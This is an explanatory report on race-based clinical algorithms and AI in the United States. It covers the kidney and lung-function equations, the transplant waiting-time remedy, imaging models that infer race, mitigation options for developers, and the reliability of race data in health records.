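# Governing race-based clinical AI: data collection, fairness monitoring and the reach of health regulation

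## What is race-based clinical AI, and what about it needs governing?

Race-based clinical AI refers to medical formulas and computer models that use a patient's recorded race or ethnicity as an input. They are a type of prediction model, which turns facts about a patient into a risk, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Some prediction models are simple enough to fit on a card. AFT's *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity* gives the example of the score that ranks Americans waiting for a liver transplant, which is calculated from a handful of blood results such as bilirubin and creatinine. Other models are trained on a very large number of health records and are too complex for a doctor to work out by hand. Hospitals use prediction models to estimate patients' risks. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* cites a 2025 survey across 16 states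 in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, for purposes that include detecting fraud and deciding in advance whether to pay for a treatment.

A race-based model uses race or ethnicity as an input. A race-blind model does not, but it may still work better for one racial group than for another. Rules that covered only race-based tools would therefore leave much of this unequal performance unaddressed.

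For example, a hypothetical hospital wants to predict which heart-failure patients will return within 30 days of going home. Its nurses have time to phone only some of them, so it wants a model that estimates each patient's chance of returning. The nurses will phone everyone whose estimated chance is above 15%.

### How race gets into a model

Many models of this sort add up weights. Each input (age, a blood test, the number of earlier admissions) contributes a number to a sum s, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the sum into a risk between 0 and 100%. Suppose one patient's sum is −2, which gives a risk of about 12%, and no nurse calls. If the developer has programmed the model to add 0.5 whenever the race field is "Black", a Black patient with the same results has a sum of −1.5 and a risk of about 18%, and a nurse calls. This is race as an explicit input, which WFSU News' *Race-adjusted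 medical test scores harm Black patients* (2026) describes as different scores for patients with identical test results.

In real tools, adjusting for race can raise or lower a patient's estimate. The long-used American calculator for ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke gives Black patients a higher estimate than others with an equivalent risk burden, which may lead doctors to recommend statins to more of them, according to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*. A 2007 calculator for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean gave Black and Hispanic women an estimate 15–18% lower than white women's, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*. When researchers tested that calculator on diverse groups of patients in the United States, Canada and Sweden, they found no evidence that the race categories meaningfully improved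 it. Its 2021 successor uses clinical facts such as chronic hypertension instead. The standard equation for kidney function also included a checkbox for race for years, which is the source of the title of The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025).

Data can still reflect race after the race field is deleted. *AI in Health Care May Worsen Medical Racism*, a white paper by Grant for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes a commercial tool that many hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The tool did not use race as an input. It predicted what each patient would cost, and the hospitals treated that cost as a measure of need. But Black patients had spent less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be much sicker to get the same recommendation. Past cost was a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, and it reflected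 the history of unequal access to care. A ZIP code can be a proxy for race itself, since many American neighborhoods remain segregated.

Medical images may also contain information about race. In a 2022 study that Grant discusses, Judy Wawira Gichoya and colleagues found that deep-learning models could infer patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans with 80–90% accuracy. Human specialists cannot do this, and the researchers could not tell which part of the image revealed race. A model that can infer race does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis, but a developer cannot rule that out merely by showing that race is not among the model's inputs.

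A model may also perform worse for some patients. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black patients return to the invented hospital within the month, and that the model had flagged 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome whom it flags, is 80% for white patients and 60% for Black ones, so 20 more Black patients than white patients went home without a call. This can happen even if the model has no race field and no obvious proxy for race, for instance when one group gets its care at several clinics and has thinner records at each. Grant notes that most machine-learning studies in dermatology left out information about skin tone, and that some of the models performed worse on darker skin. The error can also come from the data a model receives. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, are less accurate on darker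 skin, and this error carries over into a model that uses their readings.

Most documented cases concern Black patients. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, a paper for hospital leaders, finds that the evidence is most extensive for anti-Black bias and has gaps for other groups. A small number of known failures among Native American patients, for example, is therefore weak evidence that the tools work for them.

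### What the race field records

Race in a health record is a category recorded on a form. Patients may select it themselves, a clerk may ask them, or staff may guess from their appearance. The available categories vary by country and change over time. *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* points out that people with similar looks and genes may be classified differently in different societies. Ethnicity is a separate idea that refers to shared culture, national origin and language, though many forms combine the two.

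Ancestry is a separate concept, referring to where a person's ancestors lived and the DNA inherited from them. A genetic variant is narrower still, a particular difference in DNA that a laboratory can test for. Sickle cell disease shows how much these can differ. The variant behind it is common among people whose ancestors lived where malaria was common, which includes much of Africa, but not all of it, and parts of India, Arabia and the Mediterranean. "Black" is a rough guess at that ancestry, and the ancestry is a rough guess at the variant, which a blood test can find directly.

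There is some dispute about how rough the guess is. Self-identified race correlates with how frequent some genetic variants are in a population, according to *Ingestive Behavior and Precision Nutrition*, so Grant goes too far in writing that racial categories have no relationship to biological factors. The same paper adds that race alone cannot predict one person's genotype or response to a drug. This limit matters more for a clinical model, which makes its estimate for one person at a time. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, tell researchers not to use race as a proxy for human genetic variation, and *Prioritizing precision* extends that recommendation to the study of gut and skin microbes. Journal editors broadly agree in *Guidance on use of race, ethnicity, and geographic origin*.

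However, the same editors add that researchers may still need racial categories to define the populations that have had worse health and worse care. A hospital also has to know which of its patients are Black to learn whether its model misses more Black patients. Auditors therefore need data on race, even though a developer may have good reason to keep it out of a model. KFF reports that this data is often missing or wrong in American health records.

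### How common the tools are

Medicine has been moving away from explicit race inputs. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions had dropped race-based tools by November 2026. Axios' *Philadelphia hospitals drop race-based algorithms* (2024) reports that 13 Philadelphia-area health systems committed in 2024 to removing race from four common tools, including those for lung function, anemia in pregnancy and donor kidney quality. Progress is slow and goes tool by tool. New York City's health department set up a coalition with three priority algorithms, and the department's *CERCA Program Evaluation 2021–2023* lists the removal of race adjustment from one of them, across seven health systems, among the successes of the coalition's first two years.

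*The Long Tail of Bias*, a 2026 brief published by the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF), covers lesser-known race-based tools. The Digital Medicine Society, the nonprofit that wrote it, found such tools still embedded in the software that holds California's health records, in laboratories' reference ranges (the bands that mark a result as normal or abnormal), in clinical guidelines, in departments' own protocols and in vendors' products. The society campaigns for the removal of these tools and treats them as harmful in general, which not every specialist would accept. But its central finding, that nobody keeps a consistent inventory, is hard to dismiss. Without one, nobody can say what share of tools in California are race-based, and "widespread" is about as exact as the evidence allows.

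There is no list of these formulas because each is seldom a single product with a single owner. A specialty society publishes the formula, a laboratory prints its result, a software company codes it into the health record, a department copies it into a protocol, and an insurer may write it into the conditions for payment. Each of them has a copy, and none is responsible for finding the others. According to the Digital Medicine Society's *De-implementing Racial Bias in Healthcare*, a hospital that changes its kidney equation has to remove the old one from laboratory reports, put the new one into its record software and then check that outside laboratories have made the same change. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies' *Reconsidering Race in Clinical Algorithms* (2023) lists the work that remains after a tool is found: getting data to model an alternative, changing clinicians' habits,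 and explaining to patients why their numbers have changed.

Government has no master list of the algorithms hospitals use either. In August 2022, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wanted to investigate hospital algorithms for racial bias. He had to write to 30 hospital chief executives to ask which commercial programs they used to support clinical decisions, schedule operating rooms and guide billing, LAist's *After Election Win, California's AG Turns To Investigating Hospital Algorithms* reported. The answers showed that hospitals relied on the vendors' own assessment that the tools were unbiased and had little insight into how the vendors had modeled the data, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

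### One model from first record to latest update

The invented hospital's model shows where the decisions fall, and who might make them.

The hospital starts by pulling five years of records that its staff made to treat people, and uses them for a second purpose. This raises questions about who collected each item, from whom and with what permission, whether the hospital may reuse it, and whether the race field matches what the patient would have answered if asked. The hospital's privacy office and research ethics board handle these questions locally. Above them is the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the federal department that writes the national privacy rules for medical records and runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans.

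The developers then train the model, making choices that look technical. If they define the outcome as a return to the same hospital, patients who go to a different emergency room will count as successes. If they include race, they should be able to say what they think it measures. No agency supervises this step, so developers mostly oversee their own work. Professional bodies can publish standards, and Runquist gives hospital leaders written criteria for when a model should keep race or ancestry as a variable.

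The next step is to test whether the model identifies returning patients equally well in each group, and whether 18% of the patients given an 18% risk do return, whatever their group. Developers often don't check. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a count by Ingraham and colleagues, who found an equity analysis in only 5 of 84 studies of decision-support tools for surgery. An outside examiner could require one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency within HHS that oversees drugs and medical devices, reviews prediction models before sale if they legally count as devices and are not exempt.

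Suppose the model does well and a company sells it to a second hospital, with different patients. The buyer needs to know what data the model was trained on and whether anyone has tested it on people like its own patients. The health-IT office of HHS, long known as the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, certifies health-record software and can make disclosure about predictive tools a condition of certification. Inside the hospital, a committee of clinicians, data staff and lawyers may decide which tools to buy and on what terms. Runquist argues that the leaders who buy, deploy and monitor AI have the most direct influence over whether it narrows or widens disparities, and offers them model contract clauses and an audit checklist to use before purchase. Many are not equipped to use that influence. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes an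 industry study in which 93% of health systems had deployed AI, but under half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

In use, the model's score helps determine which patients get a phone call. Someone chose the 15% cutoff, and a lower one would have caught more people but required more calls. Nurses may overrule the score, or come to follow it without thinking. If the model passes over Black patients who needed a call, the question is whether the vendor, the hospital or the nurse is accountable to them. The Office for Civil Rights at HHS enforces the federal bans on discrimination in health care, but a 2026 rule, examined in KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), has narrowed what the department counts as discrimination.

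The model and the conditions it runs in also change over time. The hospital opens a clinic in a new neighborhood, a laboratory changes its equipment, the vendor ships a new version, or an input disappears. Medicare lost an input in July 2025, when its officials stopped collecting some race and ethnicity information that its mortality calculations for dialysis centers had used. Researchers found that the change could make thousands of centers appear to perform better or worse, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026), and a center's rating could improve from one year to the next with no change in its care. After a change like that, somebody has to retest the model for each patient group, and somebody needs the authority to switch it off. The vendor can run the test only if hospitals send it data on patient outcomes, and the hospital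 can switch the model off only if it knows the model is running.

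## When does using race in a clinical model help patients, and when does it harm them?

Whether using race helps or harms patients depends mostly on what decision the model's estimate informs and what race is a proxy for. A race adjustment that raises an estimate can lead to more care or less. With the American heart-risk calculator, higher estimates for Black patients can lead to statin treatment. The old kidney equations also gave Black patients higher estimates, but these indicated healthier kidneys, so treatment came later.

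### The kidney equations

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is difficult, so laboratories calculate an estimate (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. In the United States, adults begin accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant when they start dialysis or when their eGFR falls to 20 milliliters per minute, scaled to a standard body size, whichever comes first.

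Creatinine depends on muscle as well as on the kidneys, so an equation that uses it to estimate kidney function needs other facts about the patient. The first widely used equation came from a 1999 study, Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD), and had six inputs, including whether the patient was African American. Studies from the 1990s had found higher creatinine in Black participants, and the MDRD researchers justified the race input by writing that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call this idea a misconception without evidence. The MDRD equation raised every Black patient's estimate by 21%. Its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, raised it by 16%, and a 2012 version that added a second blood marker, cystatin C, raised it by 8%.

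Suppose a patient's creatinine, age and sex give an estimated kidney function of 19. That is below the threshold of 20, so her waiting time for a transplant starts unless she is recorded as Black. In that case, the CKD-EPI equation multiplies 19 by 1.159, which gives 22, and her waiting time can't start until her kidney function declines further. The multiplier delayed every Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was between 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159) and 20. If this patient's unadjusted estimate falls by 2 a year, it takes about 16 months to fall from 20 to 17.3. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years, so the delay could add substantially to her wait.

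In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the use of race in estimating kidney function. In 2021 it recommended a new CKD-EPI equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. Some specialists thought this sacrificed accuracy for political reasons, while others thought that recording race as a yes-or-no variable had never been scientifically sound.

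Both sides can find support in the accuracy results. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, compared several versions with directly measured filtration. The old equation, with its race multiplier, overestimated Black participants' filtration by a median of 3.7 units. With the multiplier removed, it underestimated their filtration by 7.1. The new equation, refitted without race, underestimated it by 3.6 and overestimated everyone else's by 3.9. For Black participants, the new equation's error was therefore about the same size as the old one's but in the opposite direction. The participants' kidney function varied widely, so these figures do not apply directly to patients with filtration near 20. Race-free equations that included cystatin C were more accurate, with smaller differences between the groups.

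For a transplant, an estimate of kidney function that is slightly too low is safer than one that is slightly too high, because it puts the patient on the list sooner. The balance is less clear for drug doses, because doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when the kidneys are weak. An estimate that is too low can therefore lead to too little medicine, and one that is too high can lead to a toxic dose. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organizations called for a nationwide move to the race-free estimate for medication decisions too.

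### Giving back the lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national waiting list, barred transplant programs from using the race-based equations as of July 27, 2022. The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late because of those equations. In December 2022, OPTN's board approved a second policy, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022), which took effect the next month. It gave every kidney program a year to search its list for patients the equations had delayed.

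A candidate qualifies if the list records them as Black or African American and a document shows that their estimate was once above 20 but would have been 20 or less without the race term. The program looks for the oldest such result and sends it to the network, which moves the start of the candidate's waiting time back to that date. The remedy therefore relies on the same race field as the harm. Poff (2025) explains in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* that programs do not assess candidates recorded as White. An error in that field can therefore deprive someone of years of waiting time credit.

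Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national study of the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They used an interrupted time series, which tests whether an outcome jumps from its earlier trend when a policy begins. The study covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black, between January 2022 and June 2025. According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 candidates received credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. The mean gain was therefore 2.4 years, higher than the median because some candidates got back far more time than others. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate among all other candidates did not change significantly.

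Both rates then fell slowly, by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month. Pranav Garimella, the American Kidney Fund's chief medical officer, told HCPLive that the gain had leveled off because the policy had by then restored the waiting time candidates had lost in the past. This may be part of the reason, but it does not explain why the rate fell just as fast among candidates who had no lost time to restore.

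The study had no randomized comparison group, so anything else that changed in early 2023 could have contributed to the jump. By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), but some of them would have received one anyway. The claim that nobody lost out is also uncertain. According to an editorial published with the study, the data debunked "zero-sum concerns". Khazanchi was more cautious, telling Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, that the supply of kidneys may have grown in those years. Credits move some patients ahead of others in the queue, so if supply was growing, other candidates could have kept the same transplant rate and still received fewer kidneys than they would have without the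 credits.

Many Black candidates got no credit. Oza reports that 27% received it, and the Inquirer reports that under one in three did. The study's counts imply about 37%, so the reports probably use a different denominator. These are shares of all Black candidates, including those whom the multiplier never delayed. Nobody knows what share of eligible patients the policy missed, because a patient counts as eligible only once somebody finds the old test result.

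At one hospital, that search often failed. Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients identified through the national list as possible candidates for credit at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant center in Illinois. Of these, 109 received credit, ranging from one month to 21 years. The hospital could find no qualifying laboratory result for another 104, and the other 61 had already left the list, received a kidney or died. In two other single-hospital studies, 26% and 54% of patients got time back. Patients have their blood tested in emergency rooms, primary care offices and commercial laboratories, and a transplant center may not have access to those records. Some patients have no early results at all because they learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy inherently favors people who had consistent access to care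 and might be making some other inequities a little worse.

The network has since tightened the policy. From September 2025, OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) required each program to write down how it confirms a candidate's race and which sources it searches for old results. Programs also had until September 11, 2026 to tell everyone who had joined the list since January 2024 whether they were eligible.

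The policy still appears to be in effect. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, describes it that way on its question-and-answer page, though that text dates from March 2024. There was no public sign of a repeal by early December 2026. But the political climate has changed. A Medicare rule of May 2026 says that decisions about allocating organs "should not be made on the basis of race", as The Federalist (2026), a conservative outlet, reported with approval. The rule governs a payment pilot for transplant hospitals and refers to the network's own allocation framework, so it does not change the waiting-time policy. Still, a remedy open only to Black candidates is an obvious target for a legal challenge.

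Patients have also sued over the original harm. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran's civil-rights suit proceed against the United Network for Organ Sharing, the contractor that has long run the transplant waitlist (Caulder, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*, 2026). The same month another federal judge was considering whether a similar case could go forward as a class action (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026).

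### Lung tests, where the same change helps and hurts

The kidney estimate mostly informs medical decisions, and for a transplant it is fairly clear which error is worse. Lung testing is harder to judge because the same result is also used to decide who gets a job or compensation.

In a spirometry test, a person blows into a machine that records how much air comes out in the first second. Tall people have bigger lungs and older people weaker ones, so doctors compare the result with the volume that a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. From 2005 the main American and European lung societies recommended equations that also took race into account, and these predicted lower volumes for Black people than for white people. In 2022 researchers from the Global Lung Function Initiative produced an averaged equation, GLI-Global, which gives equal weight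 to four racial groups and does not vary its predictions by race. It is now the only equation the two societies recommend.

Suppose two women of the same age and height take the test, one Black and one white. The Black woman blows 2.4 liters and the white woman 2.5. The old equation expects 2.8 liters from the first, so she is at 86% of normal, and 3.2 from the second, who is at 78%. If a clinic investigates anyone under 80%, it calls back only the white woman. The averaged equation expects about 3.05 liters from both. Now the Black woman is at 79% and the white woman at 82%, and the clinic calls back only the Black woman. (The volumes and the cutoff are invented.)

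James Diao and colleagues estimated the effects of the switch across the United States in a 2024 study, *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*. The switch could change whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing. Diagnoses of impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Yearly disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. Eligibility for certain jobs would change for about 2.3 million people.

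For a Black patient, a lower lung-function score can bring an earlier diagnosis, a higher place on the lung transplant list or a larger disability payment. It can also rule out work as a firefighter or make a surgeon less willing to remove a lung tumor. Race adjustment in lung testing has a mixed history for the same reason. In the nineteenth century, the slaveholders' physician Samuel Cartwright used spirometry to argue that Black people had deficient lungs. But *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) points out that in 1978 the federal workplace-safety agency made a racial scaling factor compulsory in its cotton-dust standard to stop employers from turning away Black applicants.

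Whether it was ever right to expect lower lung volumes in Black Americans depends on why their average is lower. If the cause is polluted air, dangerous work and poverty, an equation that treats the lower volume as normal hides damage. But if part of the gap has nothing to do with harm, an equation that ignores race will label some healthy people as sick. Using the averaged equation also means assuming an answer. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that it moves the expected value for Black adults 62% of the way from the old Black standard to the old white one, which amounts to assuming that harmful exposures cause 62% of the gap. An earlier study of theirs could attribute only 26% to social and environmental factors. That estimate is probably low, since a survey cannot capture every exposure in a person's life, but the 62% is a by-product of giving four groups equal weight, not a medical judgment.

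The better argument for the averaged lung-function equation is based on patient outcomes. Several studies found that Black and white patients who exhale the same volume of air have about the same risk of death, so a race-specific equation can give different scores to two people with the same prognosis. This supports using the averaged equation in the clinic, but it doesn't settle what a fire department should use in hiring. When average volumes differ between groups, a single equation can't produce both equal pass rates and scores that indicate the same prognosis in each group.

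Another common argument, that dropping race did not make the scores worse at predicting illness and death, is weaker than it sounds. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested an absurd equation that set the same expected volume for every adult, regardless of age, sex or height. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 for predicting death within ten years, against 0.64 for the averaged equation and 0.60 for the race-specific one. It probably scored highest because older people blow out less air and die sooner, whether or not their lungs are diseased.

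### The case for keeping race

David Jones, a psychiatrist and historian of medicine at Harvard, told The Markup that many clinical tools that use race were "a well-intentioned progressive effort to do well by Black patients", but that their designers didn't check carefully enough how they worked in practice. Good intentions do little to justify the kidney multiplier. Some specialists, however, have checked how their tools work and still want to keep race in them. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that two medical societies refused to remove race from their calculators, one for the risks of chest surgery and one for fractures from weak bones. Both judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved groups.

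In a 2024 paper, *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson give an argument for using race that doesn't depend on any claim about biology. A family history of colorectal cancer is an important warning sign, but records of it are less reliable for Black patients, whose relatives may have had less access to diagnosis. The same recorded history can therefore indicate a different level of risk for a Black patient than for other patients.

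Suppose that 20 of every 100 people have an affected relative, and that 6% of them get cancer, compared with 2% of everyone else. A clinic records every white patient's family history but only half of the Black patients' histories. Among white patients with no affected relative on record, the risk is 2%. Among Black patients with none on record, the risk is about 2.4%, because some have an affected relative who wasn't recorded. A race-blind model has to give both groups the same risk estimate, which will be too low for the Black patients. A model that knows the patient's race can learn that the lack of a recorded relative is weaker evidence of low risk for Black patients.

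Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson compared cancer risk models with and without race, using data on 77,836 adults in a long-running study in the American South. Family history predicted cancer better for white participants than for Black participants, and the race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could get more of them screened.

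This is good evidence that deleting race can deprive Black patients of care, but weaker evidence for keeping race permanently. The race term may also reflect other causes of higher risk that the model left out, such as poorer access to earlier screening. If the problem is unreliable family histories, taking better ones would help each patient individually, while a race term gives every Black patient the same average correction, including those whose histories are complete.

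Patients seem more comfortable with the use of race in medicine than many reformers. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others, 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as an input to a clinical calculator, and only 13% agreed that clinical decisions should never use it. Only 47% were comfortable with a postal code, a common substitute. For lung tests, 40% preferred the race-specific equation and 28% the averaged one. In a separate survey of 66 American lung specialists, 9% recommended the race-specific equation and 64% the averaged one. Public comfort with race rose to 88% if the doctor explained the reason for using it, but between 22% and 43% of respondents, depending on the tool, did not see themselves in the racial categories offered. Public approval also doesn't show that a tool works, and few people would have known how the kidney multiplier affected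 a patient's place on the transplant waiting list.

### Models that can infer race from an image

Leaving the race field out of a model that reads medical images may change little. In a 2022 study, Judy Wawira Gichoya and colleagues found that models could infer patients' self-reported race from scans. They checked whether the models were relying on known physical differences between the groups in their data, but body mass index predicted race barely better than chance (0.55, where 0.5 is chance), and breast density did little better (0.61). The models could still predict race after the researchers filtered out the fine detail in the images, and then the coarse detail. The signal was present in every part of the body they tested, so developers cannot remove it by cropping or blurring the images.

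Developers train such models on thousands of X-rays labeled with doctors' diagnoses, and the training rewards a model for matching those labels. If the doctors missed pneumonia more often in Black patients, then being Black predicts a "no pneumonia" label, and a model that can detect race from the images will match the labels better by using it. The model then learns to repeat the doctors' misses, even though the data has no race field that someone could delete.

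*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a 2024 study by Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, found that disease-detecting models used demographic information as a shortcut. Technical corrections closed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but often failed to do so on images from elsewhere. The models that held up best in new settings tended to encode less demographic information. "Race-blind" therefore means only that an imaging model isn't given race as an input, so an overseer has to test how the model performs for each group at each new site.

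### What a developer can do, and what an overseer should ask for

A developer can remove race from a model, replace it with something better, reweight the training data, or keep race and justify doing so. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews the advantages and drawbacks of these and some related techniques, and concludes that no single approach improves fairness in every case.

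Removing race is the simplest option, and it is a sensible default where the adjustment holds back care and nobody can say what it measures. The model may also need refitting, because deleting the race term from the kidney equation left a larger error than refitting the equation without race. An overseer should ask for the model's errors in each group before and after the change, near the cutoffs that matter and for every decision that uses the result. The lung equations, for example, were revised mainly with patients in mind, but the change also affected job applicants. Someone also has to decide what to do for the people the old version harmed. That is possible only if hospitals have kept the old results and can find them, so an order to retire a formula should also require hospitals to preserve its results.

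Replacing race means measuring what it stood in for. Cystatin C partly does this in estimates of kidney function. Were and colleagues cite a model for predicting hospital deaths that became more accurate for Black patients when its developers added variables such as income, language and education. Replacement is usually the best option where the data exist. But a substitute can be as crude as race. A ZIP code, for example, describes a neighborhood, and many patients would rather a model use race. A new blood test helps only patients whose clinics offer it. The overseer needs evidence that the new variable is equally complete and accurate in each group. Otherwise it repeats the problem with family history.

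Developers can reweight the data, making records from a small group count for more so that the majority doesn't dominate what the model learns. This takes little effort, but it adds no information. If a model is trained on 50 Native American patients and each is counted 20 times, it has still learned from only 50 people, and it may treat their peculiarities as general facts. An overseer should ask how many real people are in each group and why the developer chose those weights. Both questions are difficult for GLI-Global's developers. Its data on Black people come only from the United States, and at some sites the investigators gave every participant the same racial label. Its creators maintain that the weights make little difference. Developers can also generate artificial patients or train a model not to encode race, but Were and colleagues warn that artificial patients can magnify differences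 in performance and that removing race can discard clinical information.

Keeping race in a model should carry the heaviest burden of proof, because the model then applies any error in the race term to a whole group. Were and colleagues suggest including race only when it makes the model fairer and the developer clearly understands its role. An overseer could ask for a written account of what race stands for in the model, a comparison with the best race-blind version, and proof that the group whose estimate changes gets better care as a result. The developer should also say how the model handles patients who are of mixed race or decline to give their race, and how a doctor should explain the adjustment. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson's cancer model could meet much of this test, though it would need a date for checking whether better family histories had made the race term unnecessary. The kidney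 multiplier stayed in use for more than twenty years, justified by an explanation about muscle that its users had little reason to revisit.

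## How reliable are the race records that models learn from?

The race data that auditors need usually come from the health record, where hospital staff entered race while registering patients. Model developers have little influence over how staff recorded race, as *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* points out, and they often have to work with wrong or missing entries.

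### How race gets into a record

Ideally, patients answer a question about their race themselves, on paper or online before the visit. But clerks often guess from a patient's surname or appearance, according to research reviewed in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025). One reason is that staff worry the question will seem intrusive. In one study, 28% of patients were uncomfortable giving the answer to a clerk. At Children's Mercy, a pediatric health system in Kansas City, registration staff sometimes assumed a child's race to avoid asking, according to *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* (Cowden, Drake and colleagues, 2025).

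Children's Mercy staff enter a child's race at the first visit, and the entry can stay in the record for years. Technical staff may later copy it into other systems. If the entry was a guess, it can end up in a model's training data with nothing to distinguish it from a patient's own answer.

The form itself can also cause errors. The Children's Mercy record had a field called "Ethnicity" whose only option was Hispanic, and one called "Nationality" that was meant for ethnic background. Both confused staff and families, and clerks sometimes skipped the second because it was optional. Hospitals can also record race differently, which causes problems when their data is pooled. Tsalidis and her coauthors worked on a project that combines the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients. Some of its hospitals let patients tick every race that applied, while others offered a single "multiracial"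 box, so their records don't show which races a multiracial patient would have ticked.

Federal certification rules, as described in *Patient demographics and observations* (2024), required health-record software to be able to store each of a patient's races and to record a refusal to answer. The *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists that requirement for revision. The ability to store several races is of little use if the clerk enters only one.

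### The federal categories

Most American hospitals use race categories based on a standard set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. The 1977 version had four races, plus a separate choice between Hispanic and not Hispanic. People of mixed race went into whichever category best matched how their community saw them. A 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method but still allowed an observer to decide where that was "more practical", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026).

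In March 2024 OMB replaced its separate questions on race and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity with one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", which allows several answers. The seven minimum categories are now white, Black, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Hispanic or Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African. The last is new, as the government used to count Middle Eastern and North African people as white. The main reason for combining the questions was that many Latinos had been choosing "Some other race", according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). Some researchers fear that the combined question will make Afro-Latinos harder to identify. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* describes the categories as socio-political, not biological, and does not require any agency to collect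 race data.

The 2024 standard is still in force, but perhaps few federal surveys will adopt it soon. OMB (2025) moved the final deadline for agencies to comply from March 2029 to September 28, 2029, and OMB (2026) gave them until March 2027 to submit their plans. In December 2025 the government's chief statistician revealed that the administration had begun a new review of the standard, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported. The administration does not appear to have published any result by early December 2026. In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to put the new question on its largest survey in 2027.

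For years, developers will be working with records collected under both the old and new questions. Updating the old answers would require asking people again, because software can't distinguish a Lebanese American who ticked "White" in 2015 from a Norwegian American who did.

### How often the record is wrong

The most detailed recent comparison covers 4,333 children at the three largest pediatric health systems in Michigan. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, gave parents a form with the same race and ethnicity options as their hospital's record and compared their answers with the record. Exact matches ranged from 41% to 78%. Merging the options into five or six broad groups and counting each multiracial child in one minority group raised the match rates to 79–88%.

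The table shows the results by group after merging. The first figure is the share of children whose record matched their parent's answer, and the figure in parentheses is the share whose record listed no race.

| Parent's answer | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90% (1%) | 71% (8%) | 91% (6%) |
| White | 96% (1%) | 87% (9%) | 77% (8%) |
| Asian | 79% (3%) | 52% (22%) | 44% (14%) |
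| Middle Eastern | 16% (4%) | No such option | 56% (13%) |
| American Indian or Pacific Islander | 32% (0%) | 24% (9%) | 0% of 7 children (14%) |

In each system, the records were most accurate for the largest group in the sample: white patients in systems A and B, and Black patients in system C. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) cites earlier findings that race is missing from records less often for white patients. In Michigan, it was missing about equally often for Black and white children, but more often for Asian children.

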